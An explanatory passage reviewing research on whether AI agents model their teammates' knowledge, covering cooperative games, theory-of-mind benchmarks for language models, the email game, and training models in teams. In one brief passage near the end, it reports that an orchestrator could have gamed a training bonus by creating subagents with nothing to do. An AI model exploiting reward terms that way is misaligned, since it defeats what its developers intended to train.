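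McKee and colleagues had not expected people to prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one. The preference may be due to the game, in which a clumsy selfish agent takes fewer coins. In Overcooked, a competent partner earns points for both players, so people have more reason to want one. Even there, people don't always prefer the partner they score highest with, as Jha and colleagues found.

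### What AI partners can and cannot teach

Reward can teach an agent how skilled its partners are in general, because designers can easily vary partners' skill, it shows in their behavior, and it changes what the agent should do. The same should be true of partners' speed and of habits such as which way they go round a kitchen.

Agents that all train to maximize the score are unlikely to develop tastes, such as a dislike of onions, or the conventions that people teach one another in Hanabi, so designers would have to build these into the partners.

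Designers could train an agent with AI partners that infer its goal from its behavior, and the agent might learn to signal that goal. But the designers would need human data to know what people will infer. In a simpler version of their experiment, Yu and colleagues tried to predict which of two goals people would attribute to an AI. When they modeled people as expecting efficient movement, their predictions matched people's answers 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. When they modeled people as expecting others to move as humans do, the predictions matched 57.6% of the time.

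Even the better model was overconfident. Its cross-entropy loss was 0.75, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving each goal a probability of one half. Yet agents trained with this kind of belief model did better with people in the simpler game too. An agent may not need a very accurate model of what people think of it, as long as the model is good enough to make the agent show its intentions early.

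AI partners are least likely to teach an agent what people find pleasant or annoying. An agent that keeps getting in a frozen training partner's way loses reward only if the team delivers less soup, and the partner can't quit. The agent could learn what people like from their ratings, or from whether they choose to play with it again, but then it would no longer be training with AI partners alone.

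## Do language models keep track of what their teammates know?

Unlike the game-playing agents described so far, a language model learns to predict human writing before it joins any team. Predicting a story often requires keeping track of what the characters believe. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of "Little Red Riding Hood", whose plot depends on the girl not knowing that the wolf has eaten her grandmother and taken the grandmother's place in bed.

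A language model that is good at working out what a teammate knows may have learned this from novels and film scripts rather than from training for teamwork. If so, its skill is no evidence that training for teamwork produces accurate models of others. To get such evidence, researchers would have to show that the training improved the skill.

Models seem to learn something about beliefs from text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two fairly small language models and trained linear probes on their internal activity. The probes could separately detect what the main character believed and what was true. Changing the activity along the directions the probes had found also changed the models' performance on theory of mind tasks. Bortoletto and colleagues found that larger models represent beliefs more reliably, but that small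 changes in wording, even irrelevant ones, disturb how models represent other people's beliefs. In these experiments the models only read about the characters, whereas a teammate also has to act on what it knows.

### Knowing and acting

Suppose a language model agent and its teammate Ben are closing a workshop for the night. After Ben leaves the room, the agent moves the key from a drawer to a hook. When someone asks whether Ben knows where the key is, the agent correctly answers that he doesn't. It then sends Ben the message "Please lock the back door" without telling him where the key is, so Ben goes to the drawer and finds it empty. The agent showed literal theory of mind when it answered correctly about what Ben knew, but it failed at functional theory of mind because it didn't use that knowledge when it wrote to him.

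Riemer and colleagues found an extreme case of this gap in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that played the same move 100 times in a row. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player that noticed the pattern could earn nearly 1 point per round, while random play would average 0. The researchers measured functional theory of mind by regret, the best possible score minus the actual score. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves, but its regret was 0.97 points per round, about the same as for random play. If it had always played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

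The best language model in that test, Mixtral, still had a regret of 0.54. The models may have been following the textbook advice to mix the three moves evenly against an unknown opponent, which didn't suit this one. The researchers also used separate prompts for predictions and moves, so a model wasn't shown a prediction when it chose its move.

Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it only when something in the prompt calls for it, or its representation of the other's belief may not affect its choice of action. In a team task, an agent may also have a wrong belief about its teammate, have a correct belief but a bad plan, or be bad at moving objects around a simulated house.

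### The kitchen, the partner and the plan

In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate some of these causes. They wrote three multiple-choice questions about each of 66 situations from four cooperative games, including Overcooked and Hanabi. One question tested whether the model understood the environment, another whether it could work out what its partner intended or needed, and the third whether it could choose the best next action. In one Overcooked situation, the partner is about to put the third onion in the pot, and the model has to decide what to do meanwhile.

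The models did best on questions about the environment and worse on those about the partner. They had the most trouble choosing the next action, and some did worse than random guessing. GPT-4-turbo did much better than the others on all three kinds of question.

Choosing the right action usually requires understanding the partner as well as planning, so a wrong choice doesn't necessarily show bad planning. A model that wrongly thinks its partner is going for a dish will probably choose the wrong job for itself too. The clearest evidence of bad planning would be cases where a model answered the first two questions correctly and the third incorrectly, but average scores don't show how common these were.

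Agashe and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mixtral play the games. In Overcooked, GPT-4-turbo outscored agents trained by reinforcement learning in three of the five standard kitchens, though it only had to choose actions such as "pick up onion" while ordinary code worked out the steps. The models had more difficulty in Hanabi, where a player needs to consider what the partner knows. That fits the results on the questions, but the trained Hanabi agents had practiced their conventions with each other and the language models had not. Some of the models' disadvantage may have come from lacking a convention rather than misunderstanding a partner.

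### Hints for one listener and not another

In the word game Decrypto, a player has to consider two listeners who know different things. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a three-player version. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, for instance star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice gets a secret code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives a hint for each digit. From the hints "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff", Bob can work out that she means jazz, thunder and plane. Eve hears the hints but doesn't know the keywords.

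After each turn everyone sees the code, so Eve gradually learns what kind of hint goes with each number. If the earlier hint for 3 was "lightning", she may guess that "Zeus" also belongs to 3. Alice and Bob lose if Bob gets the code wrong twice or Eve gets it right twice, and they win if they survive eight turns. The players don't have to move around or plan far ahead, so failures are more likely to come from how they model one another.

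The researchers recorded ten games between human teams and an AI Eve, then replaced the human Bob with various models while keeping the human hints. The human teams won 40% of their games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning won 17%, and GPT-4o won 3%. Claude misread the code almost as rarely as people did, 12.7 times on average over the ten games compared with 11. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because each Alice wrote for a particular human partner and could adjust her hints if he misunderstood, but she couldn't adjust them for the models.

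A separate test gives clearer evidence of wrong beliefs. The researchers had models play Alice and asked them to predict Eve's guess after giving their hints. Eve guessed the code correctly about 52% of the time, but all the models except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that she would do so on nearly every turn, even the first, when she has no earlier hints to go on and only a one in 24 chance of being right. Stressing in the prompt that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference. Evidently, the models' own knowledge of the keywords influenced their predictions about a player who didn't have it.

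Lupu and colleagues also interpret this as a failure to act on a prediction, since Alice should choose different hints if she expects Eve to guess the code. But the models made this prediction only after giving their hints, and may never have considered Eve's view while choosing them.

Every model scored 10% or less on the strict version of another test, but this test is a weaker measure of theory of mind. The researchers asked Eve to guess the keywords, and in a separate prompt revealed them and asked what another interceptor would have thought they were. The strict version required the second answer to match Eve's earlier guess. A model could fail this while understanding that the other player didn't know the keywords. Most models passed an easier version that required only an answer different from the real keywords.

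Two other results from Decrypto bear on the difference between knowing what a teammate believes and acting on it. One model tested was a version of Llama 3.1-8B with extra training on belief-tracking stories. Van Duijn and colleagues report that such training can raise accuracy on belief questions by about 27 percentage points, but this model did no better at Decrypto than the original, and on average slightly worse. Simple programs that chose words by statistical similarity, with no model of what anyone believed, outperformed all the language models when Alice and Bob used the same word statistics. When their statistics differed and they drew on a wide range of hints, Alice and Bob misunderstood each other in most games, much as self-play agents do when they meet strangers.

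### Newer models in short games

Claude 3.7 and o1, the strongest models in the Decrypto tests, are now several generations old. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models released since May 2024 on a game much like the example with the key. The model reads about people moving objects between containers and going in and out of a room. Then somebody has to name what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns that person's team 1 point. Before that, the model may tell a teammate what is there, ask a teammate, or do nothing. Telling or asking deducts half a point.

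Correcting a teammate's false belief earns the team half a point instead of nothing, but telling a teammate something they already know wastes half a point. A model therefore can't do well by always sharing what it knows.

When models had to choose an action without first writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones judged what others knew about as well as the ten people Ackerman tested. When models could reason first, even older ones judged this well, and the best were almost perfect. So the strongest recent models can act on a teammate's false belief, at least in a short text game.

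Without reasoning, the models typically made the mistake of telling teammates things the teammates already knew, the opposite of the mistake in the workshop example. They also had trouble recognizing their own ignorance. None did notably better than chance at deciding whether to ask about changes they might have missed while out of the room. An agent like that could judge what its teammate knows fairly well and still fail to ask for information it needs.

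For models that answered without reasoning, adding more changes in what people in the story knew or believed lowered accuracy, while adding irrelevant events made little consistent difference. This suggests that the models were tracking beliefs and not just reacting to familiar wording.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of identical models on a game in which each player makes one move. A tailor and a surgeon see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and must choose the same word without communicating. If each knows the other's job, the natural choice is "stitches". If the tailor knows the surgeon's job but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's, the surgeon has no reason to think of cloth and will probably choose "scalpel", so the tailor should choose it too.

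Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in both versions. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller or lighter, did so only 20% to 30% of the time when just one player knew the other's job. Usually the player in the tailor's position chose as though the other player knew about tailors. In their written reasoning, the models most often got the partner's knowledge wrong or ignored it. But in many cases a model described both players' knowledge correctly and the pair still failed to match, so wrong beliefs were not the only cause.

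When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player. The researchers expected both players to choose "bicycle", the word unrelated to either job, but they didn't test whether people would. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, which could have given it an advantage.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can plan actions that change what somebody believes. The model had to get a character to believe a particular thing by moving objects or sending people into rooms, instead of by talking to the character. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its performance varied more with context than theirs did.

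### Secrets in a shared house

Good results in short games may not carry over to teams that have many things to do and few chances to talk. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 tasks for teams of mostly two or three agents in a simulated house. Each agent knows things the others don't, such as which cabinet an object belongs in, and is barred from some rooms. It can send only a few messages, sometimes just one, and often only to certain teammates. In half of the tasks, agents also have private goals.

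The team succeeds if everything in the house ends up in the required state. At the end, the researchers also ask agents what their teammates know, for example whether another agent thinks the fridge is open. Each task therefore gives a functional score for the team's success and a literal score for the agents' answers. To check that a task was physically possible, the researchers first had agents try it with all the secrets revealed to everyone, and rejected it if the agents failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information.

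The tasks come in a standard and a hard set. These are the percentages for single attempts:

| Model | Standard: task done | Standard: beliefs correct | Hard: task done | Hard: beliefs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
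| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

(Some runs were missing for the last three models, and the researchers counted these as failures.)

Juneja and colleagues emphasize that no model completed any hard task in all three attempts, while the models averaged 45% on the belief questions. But the 45% is for single attempts. When both measures require success in all three attempts, the models scored 0% on the tasks and between 2.5% and 37.5% on the questions. The gap on the hard set is therefore smaller than the one they emphasize, though it remains.

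The hard set also exaggerates how badly models do at teamwork in general. An AI system wrote the tasks using earlier tasks as examples, and for the hard set, current models had failed 90% of those examples. On the standard set, the two Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly. An agent can sometimes succeed by passing on whatever it knows, without working out who needs it. So EnactToM doesn't show that language models always understand more about their teammates than they can use.

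Completing a task also requires more things to go right than answering a question does. If a task depended on four exchanges between teammates, and the agents handled each one correctly half the time, they would complete only about 6% of such tasks. Agents could therefore score low even if they often use what they know about each other, because they don't do so reliably enough to complete most tasks.

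Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to problems with sharing or using knowledge. In one, an agent knew that a picture frame belonged in cabinet 43 but spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone. By then a teammate had guessed cabinet 40 and sent a third agent there, and that agent had no messages left. In other cases, agents asked teammates to do things in rooms they couldn't enter, or used their only message for something unimportant.

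Many of these look like failures to plan communication, since the agents were better at following a plan for sharing information than at making one. When the researchers relaxed their checks on what the secrets could contain, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because some secrets then told the agents how to coordinate.

Still, it's hard to tell from the actions of the agent with the picture frame whether it wrongly assumed that its teammates knew about cabinet 43, or knew that they didn't and put off telling them. The belief questions can't settle this because they come at the end, after the agent has seen what its teammates did. Researchers could instead pause the game before each decision and ask a copy of the agent what its teammates know. If the copy answered that nobody else knew the right cabinet, and the original still carried on with its other jobs, then the agent had an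 accurate model of its teammates and failed to act on it.

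## Does reasoning about a teammate's thoughts improve coordination?

Making language model agents think about a teammate before they act might help them use knowledge they would otherwise ignore, but it sometimes makes the team do worse. Researchers have tested this by adding an instruction to the prompt or a separate step that predicts the teammate's next move. A small example shows one reason why the team can do worse.

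Two agents must leave a room through different doors and have just collided at the left one. If each expects the other to try the left door again, both switch to the right and collide there. If each thinks one step further and expects the other to switch, both stay at the left door and collide again. They get out only if one switches and the other stays.

### Orders of theory of mind

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, built agents that reason to a fixed depth. A ToM-0 agent treats its partner as part of the scenery and responds to where it last saw it. A ToM-1 agent assumes that its partner is a ToM-0 agent, and a ToM-2 agent assumes that its partner is a ToM-1 agent. After a collision at the doors, they do the following:

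| Agent | Expects its partner to | So it |
|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | stay (in effect) | switches |
| ToM-1 | switch | stays |
| ToM-2 | stay | switches |

Mu and colleagues call two agents aligned if their orders differ by exactly one. They tested this in four tasks with agents based on Llama 3.3 70B. The first task was much like the doors. In each of 15 rounds, both agents chose A or B, and each earned 5 points if their choices differed. Every game started from a failed round. In one version the agents saw only their partner's last choice, and in another they saw how often their partner had chosen each option.

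In the next two tasks, the agents crossed a small grid to reach their own goals without blocking each other. The second grid was so narrow that one agent had to step away from its goal to let the other pass. The last task was Overcooked, in a version of Cramped Room with all the equipment arranged symmetrically. These are the ranges of average results over 30 games per pair:

| Task | Aligned pairs | Misaligned pairs |
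|---|---|---|
| A or B, last choice visible (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 |
| A or B, totals visible (points out of 75) | 75 | 0–22 |
| First grid (steps, at most 30) | 6 | 23–30 |
| Second grid (steps, at most 30) | 7–8 | 30 |
| Overcooked (steps, at most 100) | 44–51 | 84–100 |

The differences are very large, but all of these tasks require two similar agents to break a tie, which is where one would expect mismatched reasoning to harm coordination most.

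In the A-or-B game, both members of an aligned pair predict each other's next move correctly, but not always for the right reason. A ToM-1 agent playing with a ToM-2 agent believes that its partner isn't thinking about it at all. This belief is false, but the partner still switches after a collision, as predicted. With only two options, success depends on one order being odd and the other even. A ToM-3 agent would stay after a collision, just as a ToM-1 agent does, so it would succeed with a ToM-0 partner three orders below it.

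### Estimating a partner's order

Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent, A-ToM, which works out its partner's order from past play. On each turn, it simulates three partners, one for each order, to predict what the real partner will do. It picks one prediction, chooses the action that fits it best, and then checks which predictions were correct.

The researchers tried two rules for choosing which imaginary partner's prediction to use. Follow-the-Leader uses the partner with the fewest mistakes so far. Hedge gives each partner a weight of 1, multiplies that weight by e⁻¹ (about 0.37) after every mistake, and picks a partner at random with probability proportional to its weight. If only one of the three makes mistakes, its chance of being picked falls from 33% to 16% after the first mistake and to 6% after the second.

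Both versions did nearly as well with fixed-order partners as an aligned agent would have, averaging between 70 and 75 points in the A-or-B game. But two Follow-the-Leader agents playing each other scored 0. The following sequence would explain that score. Both agents start by assuming a ToM-0 partner, so both stay. Each then concludes that it has a ToM-1 partner, which will stay again, so both switch. All three partner models have now made one wrong prediction, and both agents return to their first assumption. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 points when they saw only the last choice, because their random picks eventually differed.

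An agent could do as well in this game without a model of its partner by tossing a coin after each collision and keeping its choice after each success. Two such agents have an even chance of ending the deadlock in each round, so they lose one round on average and score about 70. The game therefore shows that mismatched reasoning lowers scores, but not that agents need theory of mind to avoid this.

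Mu and colleagues also paired different kinds of agent in the kitchen task, where a coin toss would help less. The Follow-the-Leader version of A-ToM needed 48 steps on average, compared with 56 to 65 for the fixed-order agents. A conventional agent trained by reinforcement learning with a population of partners needed 49.

The effect of alignment weakened when Mu and colleagues added a third option, C, and made the model's choices more random. Misaligned pairs scored 35 to 66 points and aligned pairs 47 to 74, while choosing entirely at random would score 50. Two of the three options work whatever the partner chooses, so a wrong prediction is less likely to cause a collision. The researchers made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

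### What is a correct prediction worth?

*ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) independently tested A-ToM in three of the standard Overcooked kitchens, using Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The agents averaged 94.7 points without any added reasoning about the partner, 96.4 when prompted to consider the partner's observations, goals and likely next actions, and 98.9 with A-ToM. But an agent that worked out its next move three times and took the majority answer scored 98.7, so A-ToM's gain may have little to do with understanding the partner.

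The researchers also gave the agent its partner's actual intention and next action, taken from the partner's next turn, and it scored 117.7. Accurate information about the partner added 23 points in these kitchens, while asking the agent to infer it added fewer than 2. An agent trained to form an internal summary of its partner's thoughts achieved about half of the 23-point gain, scoring 106.7.

Wrong predictions about a teammate can harm coordination. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. One agent controlled a robot and the other a simulated human, and they could not message each other. In half of the experiments, each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. The researchers compared success with and without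 this step for four models, each under four conditions that differed in what the agents could learn from each other when in the same room.

Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest drop, from 82.3% to 75.2%, when the agents got no information about each other's activities. Its drop was only 2.4 points when the agents could see each other's activities and pooled their knowledge of where objects were. The researchers ran each setup once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain drops in 15 of 16 comparisons.

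Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent that wrongly expects its partner to do a job leaves it undone. Consistent with this, agents that made predictions usually wasted less effort on unnecessary moves, so they weren't failing because they duplicated each other's work. The predictions were often poor. Even when agents could see the whole house, the two Llama models named the wrong type of action more than half the time. (The agents could also write only 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, per step, so the prediction may have left less room for planning.)

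Seeing the partner was more useful. When agents in the same room could see what the partner was doing, such as walking or picking up an apple, all four models wasted less effort. DeepSeek's share of unnecessary moves fell from 38.2% to 28.1% without any instruction to think about what the partner would do next.

### When the partner is a copy

Developers often build teams from several copies of one model. Each copy can predict the others' actions from what it would do itself, but the others are doing the same. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting difficulty the symmetry trap.

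In their main test, two copies of a Qwen model had ten steps to collect eight targets without communicating. The only difference between them was a label, such as Leader or Follower. In some episodes, an agent could collect a target only if the other agent chose a different one, and in others only if both chose the same one. Mixed episodes had targets of both kinds. The agents succeeded in the following percentages of episodes:

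| Method | Must split up | Must choose the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction of the partner | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
| Divide the work by role | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

Predicting the partner helped agents that had to choose different targets and hindered agents that had to choose the same one. When the agents had to choose the same target, their predictions were over 90% accurate, but they could coordinate almost perfectly without predicting anything. When they had to choose different targets, accuracy was about 30%, but a wrong guess about the partner could still send them to different targets.

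In the third method, Theory of Scene, each agent works out from the visible situation, without considering what its partner is thinking, whether a target needs one agent or both. It then uses the labels to divide the work. For example, the Leader might take targets from the top of the list and the Follower from the bottom. The agents invent this convention on the spot, and it works because both arrive at the same one. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that agents that reason differently may divide the work differently, though they can correct this over several steps.

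Even when the predicting agents received the same analysis of the task and roles, they did not match the other agents' performance. Their success rate rose from 72.7% to 88.7% in episodes where they had to split up, but fell from 86.7% to 68.7% in episodes where they had to meet. Each agent still based its final choice on a prediction of its partner, and the two agents' predictions may not agree.

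Larger groups have a similar problem. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes a game in which ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know the size of the group or the others' guesses. Suppose the target is 60 and all ten agents propose 5. The total of 50 is too low, so each agent adds 2, and the new total of 70 is too high. The group would have hit the target if only five agents had added 2.

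Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a made-up personality, and 200 with both personalities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The added instruction made agents settle into more distinct and stable roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others. It did not significantly change how often groups found the target. It may have helped indirectly by making the agents' guesses more complementary, but this effect was small and just short of significance (p = 0.053).

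Reasoning about the other agents could also lead to endless loops. When Riedl repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, some agents got stuck trying to reconcile their own strategy with the group's confusing feedback. Some of these loops involved agents trying to model one another's reasoning.

### Deciding what to tell whom

Adding theory of mind has given clearer benefits in conversations where agents hold different information. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 workplace scenarios for teams of three to five agents. Each agent has some facts it may announce to everyone, some it may share only in private messages, and some it must keep secret. In one scenario, a manager must find the earliest date for a layoff, and the human resources agent must help without revealing that a certain employee is on protected leave.

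The researchers compared four ways of running each agent:

- **Basic:** the agent gets its goal and its rules about sharing.
- **Privacy reasoning:** before each message, the agent also reviews its progress and checks for leaks, but doesn't model the others.
- **Coach:** a separate call to the same model analyzes what each of the others knows, wants and thinks about the agent, and passes on its notes.
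- **Belief tracker:** the agent keeps a running record of the same kind and updates it as messages arrive.

Another language model scored the conversations on whether agents shared what they should, asked the right colleagues for what they needed, did so quickly, and kept secrets. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a very low score on one measure pulls the whole score down.

With GPT-4o, the coach cut the rate of critical privacy violations from 9.2% to 1.9% and raised the overall score from 15% to 32%. With the belief tracker, the overall score was 40% and the violation rate was 2.7%. (The paper's abstract gives the coach's score as 40% and its reduction in violations as 9.9% to 2.2%, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Both methods improved the overall score of all six models tested.

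Some of this improvement came from adding any structured reasoning at all. Privacy reasoning alone raised GPT-4o's overall score to 28%, a gain about half as large as the belief tracker's. For GPT-5, the strongest model, it accounted for most of the gain, raising the score from 53% to 59%, compared with 62% for the coach. Modeling the other agents seems to have helped more with GPT-4o's privacy violations, which privacy reasoning barely reduced. But the coach also used an extra model call on every turn, and YS and colleagues did not test an extra call that ignored the other agents.

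None of the methods much improved agents' ability to ask for information. GPT-5 with the coach scored 0.29 out of 1 on asking and 0.78 on sharing. The rules specified what each agent could share, but the agent had to work out for itself what it was missing and who might know. Agents exchanged most of their information within four rounds and then often repeated themselves.

### Does it depend on the model?

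Weaker models gained most from the coach and the belief tracker, but this pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents supply a simulated city with food, medicine and security. The agents posted messages to one another, and the score was the average health of the city's districts after each agent had taken seven turns. The researchers could add a section where an agent wrote what it expected the others to do, and another where it wrote its own beliefs about the city for a logic program to check.

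The experiments used five models released in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o did well in every configuration, so the additions had little to improve. Less capable models often predicted their teammates wrongly and coordinated badly as a result. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model whose size is public, did best with the predictions alone and worst without them. The agents were also telling each other their plans, so they probably had less to predict than in a game without messages.

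In the word-matching game that Rocca and colleagues designed, stronger models benefited more from prompts to reason about the other player. When neither player knew the other's job, most models almost never chose the expected word. Instructing them to reflect on the other player's identity and knowledge raised the rate to between 10% and 30%. In general, prompts to reason reduced accidental matches, but only the most capable models reliably made more of the intended matches as a result. A model that can't keep track of who knows what may reason at greater length but still start from a wrong premise.

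### Why more layers may never be enough

A classic result in game theory shows that, in some situations, these problems would remain even if agents modeled each other accurately to any finite depth.

It grew out of the coordinated attack problem, which *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* traces to a 1978 work by Gray. Two generals on separate hills want to attack together, and neither will attack without being sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messengers, who may not get through. The first general sends a plan but can't be sure it arrived, so the second sends an acknowledgement. The second general can't be sure the acknowledgement arrived, and so on, so no number of messages can make both generals sure enough to attack.

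The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that players without common knowledge can fail to coordinate even if they only want the best expected payoff and don't insist on certainty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* describes a version of Rubinstein's game in which two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. In situation 1, which has a probability of 51%, each gets 2 if both choose A. In situation 2, each gets 2 if both choose B, and a player who chooses A gets 0. In either situation, a player who chooses B alone loses 4.

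Only Lizzi learns which situation they are in. In situation 2, her computer automatically emails Joanna's, which confirms receipt, and the computers keep confirming each other's messages until one goes missing. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of going missing. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

1. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, she is about 99% sure that they are in situation 1, so she chooses A.
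2. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either her message or Joanna's reply went missing. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because the reply can go missing only if the message arrived. In that case, Joanna will choose A. So B is worth at most −4 × 0.5025 + 2 × 0.4975, or about −1, and Lizzi chooses A.
3. If Joanna's computer has sent one reply and heard nothing more, the reply probably never arrived. Lizzi is then in the position described in step 2 and will choose A, so the same calculation leads Joanna to choose A.

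The same argument extends to any number of messages. On average, the computers send 100 before one is lost. By then both players know that they are in situation 2, each knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers, all of them correct. They still choose A and get nothing. If a public announcement had made the situation common knowledge, they could both have chosen B and received 2.

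Lizzi and Joanna would do better here with shallower reasoning. Suppose Lizzi chooses B whenever they are in situation 2, without wondering what Joanna knows, and Joanna expects this and chooses B whenever she gets a message. They would then coordinate 99% of the time in situation 2.

The result also depends on the payoffs. If choosing B alone loses 4, a player needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will choose B, but her doubt about the last message leaves her just under half sure. If the loss were 1, she would need to be only one-third sure. Lizzi could then choose B in situation 2 and Joanna could choose it after any message, and neither would have a reason to change. *Common Knowledge, Regained (2023)* describes a coordinated-attack game in which the players are unsure about each other's timing, yet the best equilibrium still leads to successful attacks.

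Changing how the players communicate can help even when the loss is large. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose that in situation 2 the mediator emails each player once, and each email has a 1% chance of going missing. A player who gets the email is 99% sure that the other got it too, so B is worth about 1.94 to her if the other also chooses B after getting the email. The players can then coordinate on B with two messages and no confirmations, which they couldn't do with a hundred messages when one player had to inform the other.

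## Does training language models in teams make them better teammates?

Telling a language model agent to think about its teammate changes its instructions but not the model's weights. Developers can instead have several agents attempt a task together and train the model with reinforcement learning, using the team's result as the reward. If the argument for teamwork training holds for language models, this training should teach them about their teammates.

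Suppose a developer wants one agent to search for information and another to check the sources. The developer could prompt one copy of a model with "you are the searcher" and another with "you are the checker." Alternatively, the developer could assign no roles and train both agents by rewarding them when their report is correct. If reports tend to be correct when one agent checks the other's sources, this training makes checking more common.

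### From written roles to trained teams

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that developers would shift from prompting agents to work together to training them to do so. Its main example of prompting was Claude Research, where Anthropic's prompts specified the agents' roles and how many agents to start. Anthropic found that this team did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal test, though it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase users once added to get better reasoning, until training made it unnecessary. It also argued that agents working on a task can judge better than someone writing a prompt in advance how many helpers they need. It thought that within a year or two, leading laboratories might well announce models trained to coordinate.

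Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, did so about six months later. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" trained by reinforcement learning to split up a task and assign the parts to subagents it creates. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the company used the same method for its next model, K2.6, which can direct up to 300 subagents. This only partly fulfills the forecast, because the orchestrator learns to manage a team of subagents that don't themselves learn teamwork.

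A company can also run a large team of agents without training them together. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) mention in *s³* that tens of thousands of agents worked on OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes problem, but that number doesn't show how the agents had learned to coordinate.

### Who gets the credit?

When a team succeeds, it is hard to tell which members' actions the training should reinforce. One agent may have solved the problem while another repeated the first agent's work. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and the new training methods differ mainly in how they handle it.

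The s³ method compares whole teams. Four copies of a small model work on a problem at the same time and can send each other messages, and eight such teams attempt each problem. Each team's reward is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × the share of its token allowance that the team used),

where S is 1 if at least one member gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. Everything that the members of a team write then gets the same credit,

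A = (R − average reward of the eight teams) / standard deviation of the eight rewards.

If two of the eight teams succeed, then ignoring token use, every member of those two teams, even an idle one, gets a credit of about 1.73, and everybody else gets −0.58. But agents in unsuccessful teams are also idle sometimes, so over many teams training reinforces only what is more common in the successful ones. Larger teams need more data because each agent has less influence on the result.

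Moonshot avoided the problem by using frozen earlier versions of the model as subagents. The orchestrator also received two bonuses, which shrank to zero during training. One was for creating subagents, because it otherwise tended to do everything itself. The other was for subagents finishing their jobs, because it could otherwise collect the first bonus by creating subagents with nothing useful to do.

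Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, argue that an agent's partners need to learn too. They simulated a repeated game in which agents benefit from working together only after enough contributions. An agent trained with a fixed partner that contributed 50% to 70% of the time learned to avoid contributing. Two agents that learned together contributed much more. In the MAPoRL method, language models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own over several turns. The reward for each answer depends on its estimated chance of being correct and on the quality of everyone's later answers, so a wrong answer can earn some reward if it leads others to the right one.

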